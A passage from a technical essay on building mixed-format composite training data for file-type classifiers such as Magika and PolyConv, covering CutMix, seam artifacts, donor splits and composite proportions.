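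To cover everyday mixtures, a developer could count how often each pair of formats appears in a sample of the files the classifier will receive, then give common pairs the most training data. A security scanner may also need training on rare pairs that do a lot of harm. These purposes need different datasets, and a high score on one dataset wouldn't show much about performance on the other.

The files combined to make mixed training examples should come from several sources. *a first look at magika* (2024), a blog post on digital preservation, predicts that HTML on Google Drive will differ consistently from HTML in emails and web archives. If all the files came from GitHub, both parts of each composite would have patterns typical of GitHub files.

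Donor files may also be mixed, like the .txt files with CMake commands in LABELER's data. If one of those files became the "plain text" half of a composite, the label would omit CMake, and training would teach the classifier to miss it. Running a parser or an existing classifier over the donor files would catch some of these cases. People should check a sample of the remaining files.

### How CutMix joins two samples

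A well-known way to make composites comes from image recognition. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a rectangle out of one training image and filled it with the same rectangle from another. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the images and $y_A$ and $y_B$ their labels, the new sample is

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

$M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that selects which pixels to keep from the first image, $\odot$ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first image that remains. For each new sample, the program picks $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so with $\lambda = 0.7$ they are 55% as long and the rectangle covers 30% of the area. A dog image with 30% of its area replaced by part of a cat image gets the label "0.7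 dog, 0.3 cat", the same kind of soft label as in the HTML example.

An older method, Mixup, blends the two images by averaging their pixels. This makes no sense for files, because averaging two bytes can produce an unrelated character. For example, the average of < (byte 60) and f (byte 102) is 81, the letter Q. Cutting and pasting at least keeps runs of the original bytes intact.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million training photographs, CutMix reduced one network's error rate from 23.68% to 21.40%. These error rates come from ordinary photographs with one correct label each, which CutMix was mainly intended to help networks classify, so they don't measure how well the network lists everything in a picture. Yun and colleagues also pasted part of a poodle onto a Saint Bernard and mapped which pixels supported each breed. The maps highlighted the right dog in each case, so a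 network can apparently learn to recognise both parts of a composite.

### What Magika's augmentation results show

Fratantonio and colleagues used CutMix at a 5% rate when they trained the published version of Magika. It did not significantly improve accuracy on the validation set, the 1.2 million files set aside for tuning. They kept it because it had no drawbacks and might help with unfamiliar files.

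This result is very little evidence about mixed files. Every validation file had one label, so the score wouldn't have risen even if CutMix had improved Magika's ability to detect the JavaScript in a web page. The team also didn't report mixed files separately, so the average could have hidden any gain on host labels. For example, if 1% of the validation files were difficult mixtures and CutMix cut Magika's error rate on them from 10% to 5%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

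The composites may also have been a poor match for real mixtures. With random pairing, only about 14% would have combined two text formats. The rest would have included at least one binary format, in combinations such as a piece of an MP3 inside a spreadsheet. If the 5% rate applied to samples, each pass through the 24 million training files included about 1.2 million composites. The 113 types form 12,769 ordered pairs, so each pair would have occurred on average about 94 times per pass, or about 2,800 times over the 30 passes.

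Even the HTML and JavaScript composites would have looked unnatural. CutMix copies whatever is at the chosen position, so the script would usually begin and end in the middle of a statement, without the tags that tell a browser to run it. CutMix also doesn't distinguish the host file from the content embedded in it. If 70% of the bytes came from the script, the label would give more weight to JavaScript, even if the HTML still surrounded it.

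The team used random bytes and characters to teach Magika its generic labels. These improved accuracy by less than 0.05%, which is fewer than 600 files in a set of 1.2 million. But they were meant to help with unfamiliar types, and a dataset built from Magika's own 113 types is a poor test of that. Random characters also aren't a mixture of formats, so the small gain isn't evidence for or against training on mixed files.

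### Inserting the second part where it belongs

Training composites, like test files, are more realistic if the embedded part goes where the host normally holds it. For JavaScript in a web page, the program would:

1. Parse the page and list the places where a script could go.
2. Choose one at random, along with a piece of a JavaScript donor that has the required length and ends with a complete statement.
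3. Put script tags around the piece and insert it.
4. Parse the new page to check that the script is where it should be.
5. Save the host type and the start and end of every part.

Nandan and colleagues suggest a similar technique for future work, using parsers to combine portions of existing files, but their goal is to get more samples of rare languages.

In plain text and chat messages, a developer could insert commands between paragraphs and introduce them with phrases that people use, such as "run this first". These phrases need to vary, because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognize the phrases instead of the commands.

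### Learning the seam instead of the content

A mixed file made by joining two existing files has a seam where they meet, and the seam often leaves traces. One file may indent with tabs and the other with spaces, or they may mark the ends of lines differently. A sentence may break off in the middle of a word. If every mixed file in the training data has a seam and no ordinary file does, a classifier can score perfectly by detecting seams. It would then fail on a web page whose author wrote the script and the HTML together.

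The remedy is to add controls like those in the test set to the training data. The program would insert part of one HTML page into another, the same way it inserts scripts, and label the result as HTML only. If the training data has equal numbers of these controls and true mixtures, the seam alone no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to use the content.

Koch and colleagues describe ordinary files and 32 combinations of different formats, but no composites of a single format. PolyConv's high scores could therefore depend partly on detecting the seams where files were joined. Seams can't fully explain the scores, because the multi-label version also named the formats correctly in nearly all cases, and it couldn't identify PHP, for example, from a seam alone. But an attacker's files may have different seams from those in the training set. Building composites with several programs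 and using one program's composites only for testing would show how much this matters.

Training data should also include naturally occurring mixed files, because they have no artificial joins between formats. A developer can make controls from them by deleting the script from a real web page and labelling the rest as HTML. That label is correct, but the deletion leaves a small artificial join where the script was.

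### Keeping donors, pairs and formats apart

A classifier can also memorise the donor files used to make polyglots. If a photograph appears in the training data both as an ordinary JPEG and with a script attached, the classifier could learn to recognise that photograph and treat any extra bytes as a sign of a polyglot. Koch and colleagues prevented this by never using a donor as an ordinary file. Their description is less clear about whether the training and test polyglots had different donors, which matters just as much.

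The safest order is to divide the donors into training and test groups first and build the composites afterwards. Suppose a developer does it the other way round, uses each host in three composites and puts 80% of the composites into the training set at random. The chance that a test composite shares its host with at least one training composite is

$$1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$$

Copies of the same file cause the same problem, so all files from one software project should go into the same group.

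A large number of composites can come from a small number of donors. The polyglot training set has about 36,000 files per combination. In principle, 190 donors of each format could produce that many, because $190 \times 190 = 36{,}100$, though the actual number of donors may be much higher. Anyone who publishes composites should report the number of donors as well as the number of files.

Using separate donor files for training and testing shows whether a classifier can handle new files, but not whether it can handle new mixtures. To test new mixtures, a developer can leave some pairs of types out of training. Ten types give 90 ordered pairs, and a developer could hold out 18 while keeping each type in the training data both as a host and as an embedded part. A classifier trained on SQL in Python and JavaScript in HTML should also find SQL in HTML if it has learned to recognize embedded content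 in general.

Holding out a whole format is a harder test. A multi-label classifier can't identify a format for which it has no output, but a detector that only labels files "mixed" or "not mixed" might still flag files that contain it. With the polyglot dataset, researchers could, for instance, remove every file that contains RAR data from training and then test only on polyglots that include it.

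### Templates and language models

When real samples are scarce, a program can generate artificial ones from templates. The first version of pico-type learned only from artificial samples, and its accuracy fell from 94.3% on artificial text to 19.0% on real articles. Kishore made the text samples by drawing words at random from lists of 50 to 200 common words per language, and the code samples by filling gaps in fixed patterns.

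The next version trained on equal parts real and artificial data, including 5,000 Wikipedia articles and 8,709 code files from GitHub.

| Test on real data | Artificial data only | With real data added |
|---|---|---|
| Human language, Wikipedia | 19.0% | 98.2% |
| Programming language, open-source code | 3.0% | 60.3% |

The second version also trained for longer, and its Wikipedia test resembled its new training data, so the real samples may not account for all of the improvement. The code test used a separate collection, and results ranged from 98% for Rust to 2% for JavaScript and 0% for SQL. Composites containing JavaScript or SQL would be of little use to a model that can't recognise either language in a standalone file.

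These figures may be unreliable because pico-type comes from a small, single-author preprint whose results contain an inconsistency. Its label list and results table each contain 30 human languages, but 16 of those in the table, including Dutch and Polish, aren't in the label list. A classifier with the listed labels couldn't have identified Dutch, yet the table shows a score of 100% for it. At least one of the lists must be wrong or come from a different version. The sharp drop in accuracy on real text is still believable, since strings of random words don't resemble sentences.

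For file formats, Kishore used only artificial data and argued that real files wouldn't help because formats have fixed openings. One of the examples, that a JSON file always begins with a curly bracket, is false, because a JSON file can also be a list that begins with a square bracket. The approach is particularly unsuitable for mixed files. If the opening bytes always predict the label in training, the classifier can predict every training label without using the rest of the file.

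Language models can write more varied samples than templates can. For the 2025 release of Magika, Google combined Gemini's translations with what it calls "advanced data augmentation". Google claims that Magika performs reliably on formats with few real samples, but the announcement gives no separate accuracy figures for them and doesn't mention mixed files.

Translation could help create realistic mixtures. If a language model translated a Python program containing an SQL query into Kotlin, it would normally leave the query unchanged, and the new program would show no obvious sign of having been stitched together. But the developer would have to check that the query was still there and find its new position. Language models also tend to add artifacts, such as Markdown backticks around code, which would turn a supposedly pure Kotlin file into a mixed one.

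### How many composites to add

The three classifiers with known proportions differ widely.

| Classifier | Artificial samples | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Magika (2024) | CutMix composites | 5% |
| pico-type, second version | samples from templates | 50% |
| PolyConv | polyglots | 98% |

Too many composites can cause false alarms, because a classifier also learns how common mixed files are. Suppose half the training files contain a second type, but only 5% of the files in everyday use do. If the classifier's scores were accurate for the training mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In everyday use, the odds would be

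$$9 \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.5/0.5} \approx 0.47$$

which is a probability of only 32%. A developer can apply this correction after training, or choose a higher threshold using files in realistic proportions. The correction assumes that the mixed files in training resemble the real ones, which is doubtful for composites.

Adding too many examples of common pairs can also reduce recall on rare types. Nandan and colleagues trained LABELER with different limits on the number of files per type. Recall on the five rarest types rose at first as the limit increased, then fell slightly once it reached 50,000, which they attribute to the growing imbalance with more common types. A developer who added a million web pages with scripts and a few hundred files with embedded COBOL might see the same effect.

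Text mixtures will probably need more samples than binary ones. In an early test by Fratantonio and colleagues, 10,000 files per type were enough for an average F1 score above 99% on binary formats, but text formats needed more. If a classifier needs more than 10,000 files to learn a text format on its own, a few dozen composites are unlikely to teach it to find that format inside another.

The obvious experiment is to train the same classifier with different proportions of composite files and measure both the gain on real mixed files and the loss on ordinary ones. None of the papers on Magika, LABELER, PolyConv or pico-type reports doing this. The CutMix comparison covers only ordinary files, where a 5% rate did no visible harm. The two moderation studies that rechecked ordinary accuracy after retraining worked with content altered to get past a filter, which differs from a README or a web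 page.
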